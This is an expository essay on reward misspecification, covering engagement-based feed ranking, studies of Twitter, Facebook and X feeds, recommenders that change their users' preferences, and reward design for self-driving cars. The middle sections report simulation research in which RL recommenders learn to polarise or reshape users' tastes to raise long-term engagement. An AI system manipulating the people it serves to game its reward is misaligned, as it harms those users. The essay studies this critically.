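Facebook made the best-known change of this kind in January 2018, when it announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly conversations between friends and family, over passive reading and watching. According to internal documents that reached the press in 2021, the ranking gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. The emoji included an angry face, so a post that angered a user could gain five times as many points as one she liked. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry face in stages, reaching zero in 2020, after its data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation.

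The stated aim was arguably good, and more user-friendly than maximising time on the site. But the measurement was flawed, since a quarrel between cousins under a news story counts as a conversation between family members. Meta, Facebook's owner, now describes the goal as showing posts from the people, interests and ideas "that you find valuable", but its engineers still need a proxy for what users find valuable.

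In 2012, YouTube stopped rewarding views and began to reward watch time. Rewarding views had favoured misleading titles and preview images, because a view counts in full even if the viewer soon leaves. Suppose a misleading clip attracts 20% of the people who see its preview image and holds them for half a minute, while an honest lecture attracts 5% and holds them for ten minutes. If both are shown to the same number of people, the clip gets four times as many views, but its expected watch time per person shown the image is only $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ minutes, compared with $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ minutes for the lecture.

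This was an improvement for viewers and probably suited advertisers too. But it replaced one proxy with another, since minutes watched do not measure whether viewers were glad to have watched.

### Why behaviour can misreport what people value

Engagement ranking relies on *revealed preference*, the idea that people's choices show what they want. On this assumption, a user who keeps replying to mocking posts presumably wants to see more of them. Economists assume the same thing when they infer that someone who buys coffee likes it, and the assumption is often reasonable.

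Engagement is a less reliable guide to what people want when they choose quickly. Drivers slow down to look at a car crash, for example, but few want to see more crashes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) summarises an argument by Agan and colleagues that people's biases show up most in fast, intuitive thinking. A model that learns from impulsive behaviour, such as lingering on a post, will therefore tend to reproduce those biases. Narayanan was glad that Twitter's 2023 formula apparently gave no weight to pausing on a tweet while scrolling. X's 2026 formula does give it some weight, but at 0.004 points per second, it takes over two minutes of predicted viewing to match a like predicted with certainty.

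Outrage is a second source of error. Milli and colleagues also describe a theory by Brady and colleagues that people evolved to pay special attention to information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group. This may once have helped people learn from others. A system that maximises attention will learn to show them more of this information, and the formula gives a furious reply the same points as a grateful one.

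People also click out of curiosity. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jesse McCrosky, Mateusz Stalinski and a colleague ran a survey experiment, which one of them describes in ProMarket. They showed 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity, defined as rudeness, disrespect or hostility. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers then asked how much money each person would want for a future task that involved reading similar posts, since a higher price suggests a less pleasant experience. The results were mixed, but some toxic posts attracted clicks and also made people worse off by this measure.

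None of this proves that feeds show people posts they would reject on reflection. Emotional posts may receive more engagement because users choose to follow emotional people. A similar worry that YouTube's recommendations drew people into political extremism weakened when later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. To blame the ranking, researchers need to know what the same user would have seen without it and what she would have picked for herself.

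### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli and colleagues preregistered their study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the user followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. The extension covered the screen while it worked so that users did not see the tweets beforehand.

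The users then answered questions about all of these tweets (about twenty per user) in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author was expressing, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If the tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether it expressed hostility to a political out-group (the side its author opposes).

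The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much answers varied within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the out-group | +0.24 |
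| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62% of the political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one, and 46% expressed hostility to the out-group, compared with 38%. The ranking also increased sadness and anxiety, both in the tweets and in their readers. Testing 26 outcomes, as the study did, would normally produce a false positive or two, but all the significant results remained significant after a strict correction for this. The results pointed in the same direction when the language model GPT-4 judged the tweets instead of the readers.

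The last two rows matter most for reward misspecification. Twitter's own experiments had shown that its ranking makes people spend more time on the site. If time spent measured what users value, they should have liked the ranked tweets much better. They liked them very slightly better overall, and they liked the political ones less. By the users' own account, the reward performed poorly on politics, but their small overall preference for the ranked feed counts against the view that engagement ranking serves users badly across the board.

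Contrary to a popular fear, the ranking raised the share of political tweets that came from the reader's out-group, from 11% to 16%, while the share from the reader's own side rose from 48% to 50%. Readers also reported more of every emotion, good and bad, with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings for whether users come back.

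The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%). Participants also had to judge every tweet, which is unlike ordinary scrolling and may have tired them. Over the years, the ranking will have influenced which accounts people follow and what other people write, and therefore what appears in the chronological feed used for comparison. If so, the audit probably understates the effect of engagement ranking on what people see.

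*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of posts, the first 100 in each kind of feed from several hundred American users in the summer of 2023. Here too, posts in the ranked feed had more engagement, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Entertainment accounts appeared about a fifth more often in the ranked feed and political activists about a quarter more often, while posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often. Conservative posts appeared 20% more often and liberal posts 3% more often.

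We cannot confidently attribute all of this to the reward. X's ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so switching to a chronological feed changes which posts are available to show as well as their order. The ranking also contained terms unrelated to predicted engagement. In the code Twitter released in 2023, Narayanan found that paying subscribers' tweets had their scores multiplied by a factor of two to four. A cleaner test would keep the same posts and change only how they are ranked.

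### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by *stated preference*, what people say they want when asked, in a further analysis that they had not preregistered. They scored each of the twenty or so tweets that a user had rated as 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, then kept the ten with the highest scores.

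The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. So the same candidate posts can produce a more or less angry feed, depending on which measure of the user's wishes is used to rank them. The result fits a survey by Rathje and colleagues, in which American adults said that social media amplify negative and divisive posts but should not.

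However, the improvement was one-sided. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the new feed dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because readers' choices reduced attacks on their own side, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how readers felt afterwards about their own side and the other.

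A feed that never insults the user may be better for her, but it does nothing for the people her side insults, and if hostility between parties harms the public, it does little for the public either. Stated preference is only another proxy, since people may give survey answers that make them look good, or may not know what they would enjoy.

The pattern might not hold on other platforms or for other groups. Agan and colleagues found the reverse on Facebook, where ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Perhaps people favour their own race mostly by reflex and reject this when they think about it, but endorse favouring their own party. The re-ranking also used only twenty tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement formula. A larger pool might have included civil posts from the other side that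 users were happy to read. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility, they got much less hostility without pushing users towards their own side.

In practice, companies have millions of clicks for every survey answer, which is one reason engagement remains the main ingredient of most rankings.

### Political attitudes

To see whether the ranked feed changed opinions as well as showing people angrier posts, Milli and colleagues asked users after each political tweet how they now felt about both sides. Tweets from the ranked feed made them feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and better about their own side, by 0.08. But people gave these answers moments after reading, so the effect could have worn off within hours.

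The largest test of whether ranked feeds have a lasting effect on attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Working with Meta, academics led by Andrew Guess gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms, and the political content in their feeds changed considerably. There was no detectable change in their political attitudes or their *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

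The chronological feeds contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feeds, although on Facebook they contained fewer uncivil posts. Other experiments on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, even though users saw a great deal of like-minded content. These results are good evidence that engagement ranking is not a major cause of political division among its users, at least over a few months.

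Gauthier and colleagues caution that the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram switched the ranking off for people who were already using it, which would not undo any lasting effect it had already had on them. Their experiment on X therefore tested switching in both directions. They randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay with it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed before, and the rest the chronological one.

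For people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on any political attitude, just as on Facebook. But among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative. Of those who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably, and they gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. The difference on an index of all these questions was 0.12 standard deviations. As in the Meta experiment, switching had no effect on affective polarisation or on which party people identified with.

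The explanation that Gauthier and colleagues favour is that the ranked feed introduces people to new accounts. Those who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists. The researchers then looked at what these users' chronological feeds contained by the end, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the ranking off after that will go on seeing the accounts it led her to. (The next section takes up how recommenders change their users.)

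I would not lean on this result as heavily as on the Meta one.

The evidence that starting to use a ranked feed has political effects comes from only about 1,200 people, who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed before the study began. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that the groups may differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and Independents, with little change among Democrats. Researchers still need to test whether starting to use a ranked feed has political effects on other platforms.

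Even if the effect is real, ranking by predicted engagement may explain little of it. A reward that counts only replies and likes could favour conservatives if they liked and replied to more posts, but the bonus for paying subscribers or some other choice by X's owner could also favour them. The experiment, run in one summer, tested X's feed as a whole, so it cannot separate these causes.

Both experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's unchanged, so they could also miss harm that affects both groups. If politicians and newspapers write more angrily because ranked feeds reward it, their posts reach people with chronological feeds too. The null results therefore don't settle whether ranked feeds cause harm, but this possibility is not evidence that they do.

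Other experiments show that what people see on social media can affect polarisation. One changed it by moving hostile partisan posts up or down within X's feed, and another, in 2018, by paying people to leave Facebook. But leaving Facebook removes a user's friends, groups and news along with the ranking, so the 2018 result is weak evidence about the effect of ranking.

### Wellbeing and the cost of a calmer feed

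There is less evidence on wellbeing, and it does not show much harm from ranking. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on life satisfaction, whichever way people switched. For those who moved to the ranked feed, the estimate was a worsening of 0.03 standard deviations, though the true figure could be zero or around 0.1. In Milli and colleagues' study, participants felt angrier with the ranked feed, but also a little happier. An average over thousands of users could hide serious harm to a few, such as people who cannot stop scrolling at night, and neither study was designed to detect such harm.

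In an experiment described in the ProMarket article, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested how hiding toxic posts and comments affects engagement. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, it hid every post and comment that a classifier predicted at least two in ten people would find toxic. Over six weeks, an index of this group's time spent, posts viewed, reactions and advertisement clicks fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms, and their time on Facebook fell by about 9%.

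The field experiment did not measure wellbeing directly, so it is unclear whether the extension made its users better or worse off. They chose to spend less time on the product, which counts as a loss under revealed preference. But the survey experiment on curiosity found that people can click more on posts they would want extra money to read, so spending less time may not mean they were worse off. Whatever the users' own experience, hiding toxic posts also led them to write less toxic posts themselves, which benefits the people who read them.

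The platforms kept selecting as much toxic material for these users as before, even though the users could no longer click on what the extension had hidden. Six weeks of missing clicks were apparently not enough to change the predictions. A company that wanted less toxicity would probably have to change its weights or filter the posts, and accept fewer advertisement views. It would also lose some business to competitors, since users replaced part of their lost time on the platforms with time on other sites such as Reddit.

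## How recommenders change their users and suppliers

A recommender can increase a user's clicks and viewing time either by finding posts that suit the user better or by changing the user until the posts it has suit them better, and a reward based on viewing time increases in both cases.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an app can show a user either news or sensational video. News holds her attention for 10 minutes a session. Video holds it for only 6 minutes in each of the first five sessions, but by then she has acquired a taste for it, and from the sixth session on she watches for 15. Over five sessions, news gets 50 minutes of her time and video gets 30. Over twenty, news gets 200 and video gets 255. The totals are equal at nine sessions, so a system that maximizes total viewing time over more than nine sessions gets more by first changing what she likes. Heavy discounting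 of later sessions can again reverse the result. With a discount factor of 0.8, news comes out ahead even over twenty sessions.

A system that maximised one session at a time would gain nothing by starting to show her the video, since 10 is more than 6. But if it showed her five such videos while exploring, it would keep showing them, because 15 is more than 10. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive to change her taste, but her taste can still change.

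### Whether an algorithm finds the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could do this by changing what its users click on, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may lose its moderate readers, and clicks then become easier to predict because the remaining readers are more alike. Such shifts can also be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted.

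Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when it exists but an algorithm does not learn to exploit it. They built two very small tests to see when incentives stay hidden. In one, the algorithm predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable later, and so easier to predict. In the other, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting brings more reward now but less later, and the discount factor is set to zero, so the agent should always defect.

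Systems trained in the ordinary way passed these tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several copies of a system, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly alters their settings. The reward stayed the same, but failures became common. The selection step compares copies over a longer period than any one of them optimises for, so it can favour a copy that happened to make its own task easier. Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, also sometimes failed the tests.

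Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. They had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows only how the training method affects it. To counter this effect, they repeatedly moved each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but not in the simulated recommender.

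Platforms also have selection steps. Facebook's engineers keep the ranking weights that do best on live traffic, and YouTube chooses a reward by its effect on company metrics. If such trials last long enough for users to change, they could favour settings that change users, even if nobody intends it. The risk may be smaller than in the simulation, because population-based training copies whole trained models, which gives it more control than methods that adjust only the settings, such as the Bayesian optimisation Facebook's researchers described.

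A system with a long horizon needs no such outer step. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define *user tampering* as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. They trace the incentive along a causal path:

$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{opinions} \to \text{later clicks} \to \text{reward}.$$

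The app cannot observe users' opinions directly. In an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The app's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the records would easily remove this influence of hidden opinions on clicks, so the app's reward still depends partly on those opinions.

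Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated users of political content. It consistently learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, because later ones that matched their new opinions succeeded more reliably. The simulation was far smaller than any real platform, and its users were designed to shift their opinions in response to what they saw. The result is good evidence that a standard algorithm can learn to change users' opinions when doing so makes its later recommendations more successful, but it doesn't show that real users' opinions shift as easily.

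It is unclear how many deployed systems plan that far ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that major platforms, such as Facebook, have begun to use RL, but *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes RL recommenders as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. YouTube's watch page now uses an RL recommender, although its engineers build the reward from behaviour within a session, which leaves less room for a plan like the one with the sensational video.

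### Which preferences should judge the result?

Even if we generously assume that minutes measure enjoyment, whether the user was better off with twenty sessions of sensational video depends on which of her tastes we judge by. By the taste she started with, each session was worth 6, or 120 in all, so she would have been better off with the news, worth 200. The same twenty sessions were worth 300 by the taste she ended with, and 255 if we judge each session by her taste at the time, so both of these measures favour the video.

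Carroll and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained one RL recommender on engagement alone and another with a penalty for shifting preferences, then scored both against three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users have at each step under the recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
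| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without the penalty did better when judged by the users' shifted preferences, but very badly by the other two standards. The penalty lowered the score in the first row, which is closest to what a company measures, by about 30%.

A company cannot observe its users' preferences directly, as researchers can in a simulation, so Carroll and colleagues also tested estimates of them. Summed over the three rows, the true scores were 6.33 without the penalty and 16.05 with it, while the estimated scores were 8.91 and 14.87. The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly but understated the harm from the one without the penalty.

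None of the three standards is satisfactory on its own. Judging a recommender by users' earlier preferences protects what they wanted when they signed up, but it also counts against every acquired taste. If a teenager discovered jazz through a recommender and loved it for the rest of his life, that change would count as a failure. The earlier preferences may also have been poorly informed or shaped by previous recommendations.

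Judging a recommender by its users' later preferences is worse in a different way, because any manipulation that is thorough enough passes. By this standard, an app that has taught someone to want only sensational video serves her very well, and the gap between its reward and her interests disappears.

A feed of random recommendations would also shape people's tastes, so it isn't a neutral comparison. There is no particular reason to think the tastes it gave them would be more their own. It also seems odd to fault a good teacher because her pupils' tastes differ from those they would have picked up by chance.

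Perhaps what matters is how the change came about. Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence, so they prefer removing a system's incentive to change people over giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. This avoids having to rank the tastes. But a system with no incentive to change people may still change them by accident, as the app did while exploring, and someone then has to decide whether the change was good. They cannot tell from viewing time, because a persuasive argument and a mere habit can both raise it.

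We do not always have to choose between a user's earlier and later preferences, because sometimes they agree. A woman who is still watching at two in the morning may have wanted to sleep when she opened the app, and may regret staying up when she wakes. The choice is hard when the user is glad of a change that she would have refused beforehand.

### A sleep campaign that increased night-time viewing

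In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign against late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores between one and five in the morning, and removed the bonus once a user had received one of the videos. The rest of the ranking formula, which scored predicted engagement, did not change.

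The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign week, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night and 2.18% more overall. The night-time difference was still 3.6% eight weeks later, while the overall difference lasted about six weeks. The researchers found no difference among people who never opened the app at night, or in time spent on live streams, which the campaign did not cover.

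Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. Before the campaign, the system showed some users few celebrity videos and so had little data on whether those users would like them. The sleep reminders supplied that data, because a system that optimises viewing treats them like any other video. Users responded, the system updated its estimate of their tastes, and their feeds were still different after the bonus ended. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations was 3.9% larger for games and 2.5% larger for anime than in the comparison group, and 2.4% smaller for books and 1.3% smaller for current affairs. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had previously appeared alongside celebrity videos.

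On this account, the system discovered tastes that people already had. But a user who became interested in celebrities *because* of the campaign would have left much the same record, and the researchers had no survey of what users wanted before and after. They point out that the share of celebrity videos rose most among people who had previously received a moderate number, as one would expect if the system had been unsure of their tastes, but the differences between these groups are not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues also concede that the videos may have worked as advertising.

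The size of the effect also calls for some caution. Among users who saw a reminder because of the bonus, one boosted video is estimated to have increased night-time use by 93%, on a platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day. The direction of the effect is harder to doubt, because assignment was random and the sample was large. The campaign missed its stated aim but scored well on the platform's reward, which nobody had changed. The study did not measure how much users enjoyed the extra videos or how much sleep they lost, so it cannot show whether they were worse off.

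### Creators and editors

Recommenders also change the people who supply the posts. De Pasquale and colleagues describe users, recommender and creators as three coupled systems, each with an internal state $x$ and an output $y$. For a user,

$$x^{u}_{t+1} = f^{u}(x^{u}_t,\, y^{r}_t), \qquad y^{u}_t = g^{u}(x^{u}_t,\, y^{r}_t),$$

where $y^r_t$ is what the recommender shows at time $t$. The function $f^u$ gives her next state, such as her opinions, and $g^u$ her behaviour, such as a purchase or the time she spends on a post. That behaviour feeds back into the recommender. Similar equations hold for creators, who adapt to what the recommender promotes.

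De Pasquale and colleagues treat choosing a recommendation rule as a problem of controlling a system over time. They argue that a one-time correction may not last, because the feedback loops keep running and can undo it. They also point out that better predictions would not remove the problem. Small differences in score near the top of a ranking become large differences in visibility, so creators who get early engagement pull ahead even if every score is accurate. Their article is a framework for thinking about these loops and does not measure how strong they are on any platform.

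A ranking can make what people read more extreme even if creators don't change what they produce. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) shows this in a model with a fixed supply of news. Each article reports a signal about some fact, such as the benefit of a vaccine, and most signals lie near the truth. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds a further $\eta$. More popular articles appear higher up, where people are more likely to click them. Readers like or share only articles close to their own view, and readers with extreme views do so more often.

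When Germano and colleagues raised $\eta$, the weight on shares, from 0 to 100 in a simulation, the average distance between what people read and the truth grew from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what left and right read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, so a platform that maximises it would choose a high $\eta$. But if moderate readers share as readily as extreme ones, raising $\eta$ brings what people read closer to the truth. The researchers cite Facebook data in which shares came disproportionately from the political extremes for national news and politics, but not for sport or entertainment. The same weight on shares could therefore be harmful for political news and harmless for sport or entertainment.

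*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) supports this with an experiment and simulations. Compared with a neutral ranking, one that rewarded engagement and personalised the results led users on both sides to click on more extreme news from their own side, mostly at the expense of news from the centre.

Editors seem to respond to what platforms promote. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compared the print and online headlines of major US newspapers and found that the online ones were more slanted and more emotional. When Facebook announced a major change to its algorithm, the slant of the online headlines immediately moved towards that of print. If editors had been slanting headlines only to please online readers, Facebook's announcement should have made little difference. Something else that happened at the same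 time could explain the shift, but a general change in the newspapers' politics is an unlikely explanation because the study compared print and online headlines within the same newspapers.

Adaptation can be slow and is not always for the worse. Soulié and Bauer (2025) studied news outlets after a new recommender raised engagement with video posts by 44% relative to posts with pictures. The outlets took time to adjust and increased their share of video by only 4%. Their videos also became shorter and improved in quality.

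Suppliers can lose a lot when a recommender changes. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), reactions to the posts of 40 news organisations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to other pages rose. A drop in the supply of news does not explain the fall, so the outlets apparently kept posting while Facebook showed their work to far fewer people.

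In the worst case, suppliers design posts to do well on the platform's measurements. Platforms often test a new video on a few viewers, and *After One-Click Video* (2026) notes that this trial can measure the appeal of the cover and the first three seconds but not the quality of the rest. In its toy model, the amount of new content triples and all the added videos barely pass the trial. Good content then makes up only about 7% of the top recommendation pool. This figure follows from the model's assumptions, so it illustrates how good content could be crowded out but doesn't estimate how common this is.

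Users can manipulate recommenders too. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 people who used platforms with recommenders, and 32 had interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence what *other* people saw. Some readers on TikTok, for instance, organise to promote books by marginalised authors. Such campaigns can improve recommendations for people with unusual tastes, at least in the paper's model, and they also raise engagement. But they make a like less reliable as evidence of what the person who gave it wants to see.

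### How far real preferences move

There is little public evidence that any deployed recommender steers people's tastes to earn more from them later, as the simulated ones did. Field studies mostly measure political attitudes, which are easier to ask about than tastes, and their results are mixed.

Germano and colleagues compared surveys from before and after January 2018, when Facebook gave more weight to shares and comments. In Italy, people who relied on the internet to form political opinions became 4.6 percentage points more likely than others to place themselves outside the political centre; the average had been 36%. The difference appeared from about the third month. In the United States, Facebook users became 4 to 7 points more likely than users of other social media to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, from an average of 19%.

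These are sizeable shifts, but nobody assigned people to Facebook at random, and anything else that affected its users after January 2018 could have contributed. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook. An election campaign was also under way in Italy, although the estimates grew when the researchers left out the months before the vote. Affective polarisation also rose in Italy. Germano and colleagues describe the rise as about 0.9 standard deviations, but the numbers in their table imply about 0.12.

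The randomised experiments during the 2020 US election are less open to such doubts, and they detected no change in attitudes. One of them removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants spent less time on the platform and clicked on less partisan news, but their political opinions stayed much the same. Germano and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results partly to the experiments' short length and small scale, which is plausible but would be easier to accept if the survey evidence were stronger. The experiment on X did find a shift in attitudes among people who switched to the ranked feed, but not among those who switched away from it.

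Political opinions may also be a poor guide to how recommenders change people's other preferences. Someone can keep supporting the same party and still lose patience for long articles. To measure such changes, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different recommenders, ask them what they want to watch before the experiment and again some months later, and ask whether they are glad of any change.

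## Rewards and costs in automated driving

A driving system's planner is the software that chooses what the vehicle does next. It predicts how several manoeuvres would turn out, adds up the gains and losses of each, and picks the one with the highest score. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for training driving policies, scores each simulated manoeuvre on progress, keeping to the route, obeying traffic rules and avoiding collisions. Many systems also penalise discomfort, such as hard braking.

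Suppose a car detects something pale at the roadside, probably a plastic bag but possibly a person. The car's planner has three options, all legal. Using invented numbers, suppose it gains 1 point per kilometre and loses up to 0.3 points for discomfort and either 1,000 or 10,000 points for a collision.

| Manoeuvre | Progress | Discomfort | Chance of collision | Score at −1,000 | Score at −10,000 |
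|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.10 | 0 | 1 in 5,000 | −0.10 | −1.90 |
| Slow gently | 0.07 | −0.05 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.08 | −0.98 |
| Brake hard | 0.03 | −0.30 | 1 in 100,000 | −0.28 | −0.37 |

The car slows gently with the lower penalty and brakes hard with the higher one. Better predictions would not be enough for the designer to choose between the penalties, and the same is true of the weight on replies in Twitter's feed.

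### How much risk a score accepts

With a reward of +1 per kilometre and −1,000 per collision, one collision cancels out 1,000 kilometres of progress. If cautious driving covers 40 kilometres in an hour and more aggressive driving covers 45, the extra five kilometres offset an added 0.5% chance of a collision. The planner therefore accepts up to one extra collision every 200 hours, or every 9,000 kilometres.

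The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, estimated about 6.1 million police-reported crashes for 2023, when Americans drove roughly 3.2 trillion miles. That is about one crash per 850,000 kilometres. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, so an average vehicle crashes perhaps once every 500,000 kilometres. The more aggressive planner could crash over 50 times as often as the average vehicle and still score as well as the cautious one.

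The comparison is rough because police reports leave out many minor collisions and the planner's penalty is the same for a scratched door as for a death. With a penalty of 500,000, the extra five kilometres would offset only a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did similar arithmetic on rewards from published research. They compared three trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. They then worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher. For a 10-kilometre trip under the reward above, success scores 10, the crash scores 5 − 1,000 = −995, and staying parked scores 0. If $p$ is the chance of success, driving and parking score the same when

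$$10p = 995(1 - p),$$

which gives 99.5 successes per crash. The car covers 995 kilometres on those successful trips and 5 on the failed one, so the threshold is again one crash per 1,000 kilometres.

### What the published rewards got wrong

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and studied ten of them in detail, usually by writing to the researchers. They devised eight "sanity checks" for a reward. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

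| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive, without a safeguard? | 13 of 19 included hints, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenager's |
| Can the car exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, one milder one |
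| Does it leave out something important? | No count given |
| Does it count anything twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 who described their process had |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem's definition? | 9 of 10 did |

The hints in the first check are known as *reward shaping*. Designers often reward a car for staying near the centre of its lane, for example, because cars that drive well usually do this and because it gives the algorithm something to learn from before it can complete a trip. But a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. Of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied closely, none discussed such a guarantee or separated the hints from the true reward.

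For the third check, they estimated the crash rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. They do not claim to know exactly how much risk society accepts, but it forbids drunk driving, so a reward that approves of more crashes than this is probably too lenient. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. (One of the nine came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say we should not judge by real-world standards.)

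These findings concern research systems, and a policy trained on a poor reward did not necessarily drive badly. Designers also have a reason to keep collision penalties small. If the penalty is too large, an algorithm that has not yet learned to drive may learn never to move. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this happening with a reward that penalised collisions and gave nothing for progress. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the car's driving improves. I find this persuasive, because a penalty chosen to help an untrained algorithm learn was not chosen to reflect how bad a crash is.

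Designing a good reward is still hard. If a designer rewards the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Most people would prefer the second taxi. Rewards can also leave out effects on other people, such as delays from the congestion caused when many cars take similar routes.

Knox and colleagues propose expressing all rewards and costs in money, which at least makes the trade-offs visible. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of progress were worth $1, the penalty for a death would have to equal the reward for 11.6 million kilometres.

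### Driving rewards since 2021

More recent papers repeat some of these patterns, though a few examples aren't enough to tell whether rewards have improved overall. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many rewards that are still hints about how to drive, such as penalties for jerky steering. It also lists a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a car could keep earning by staying parked.

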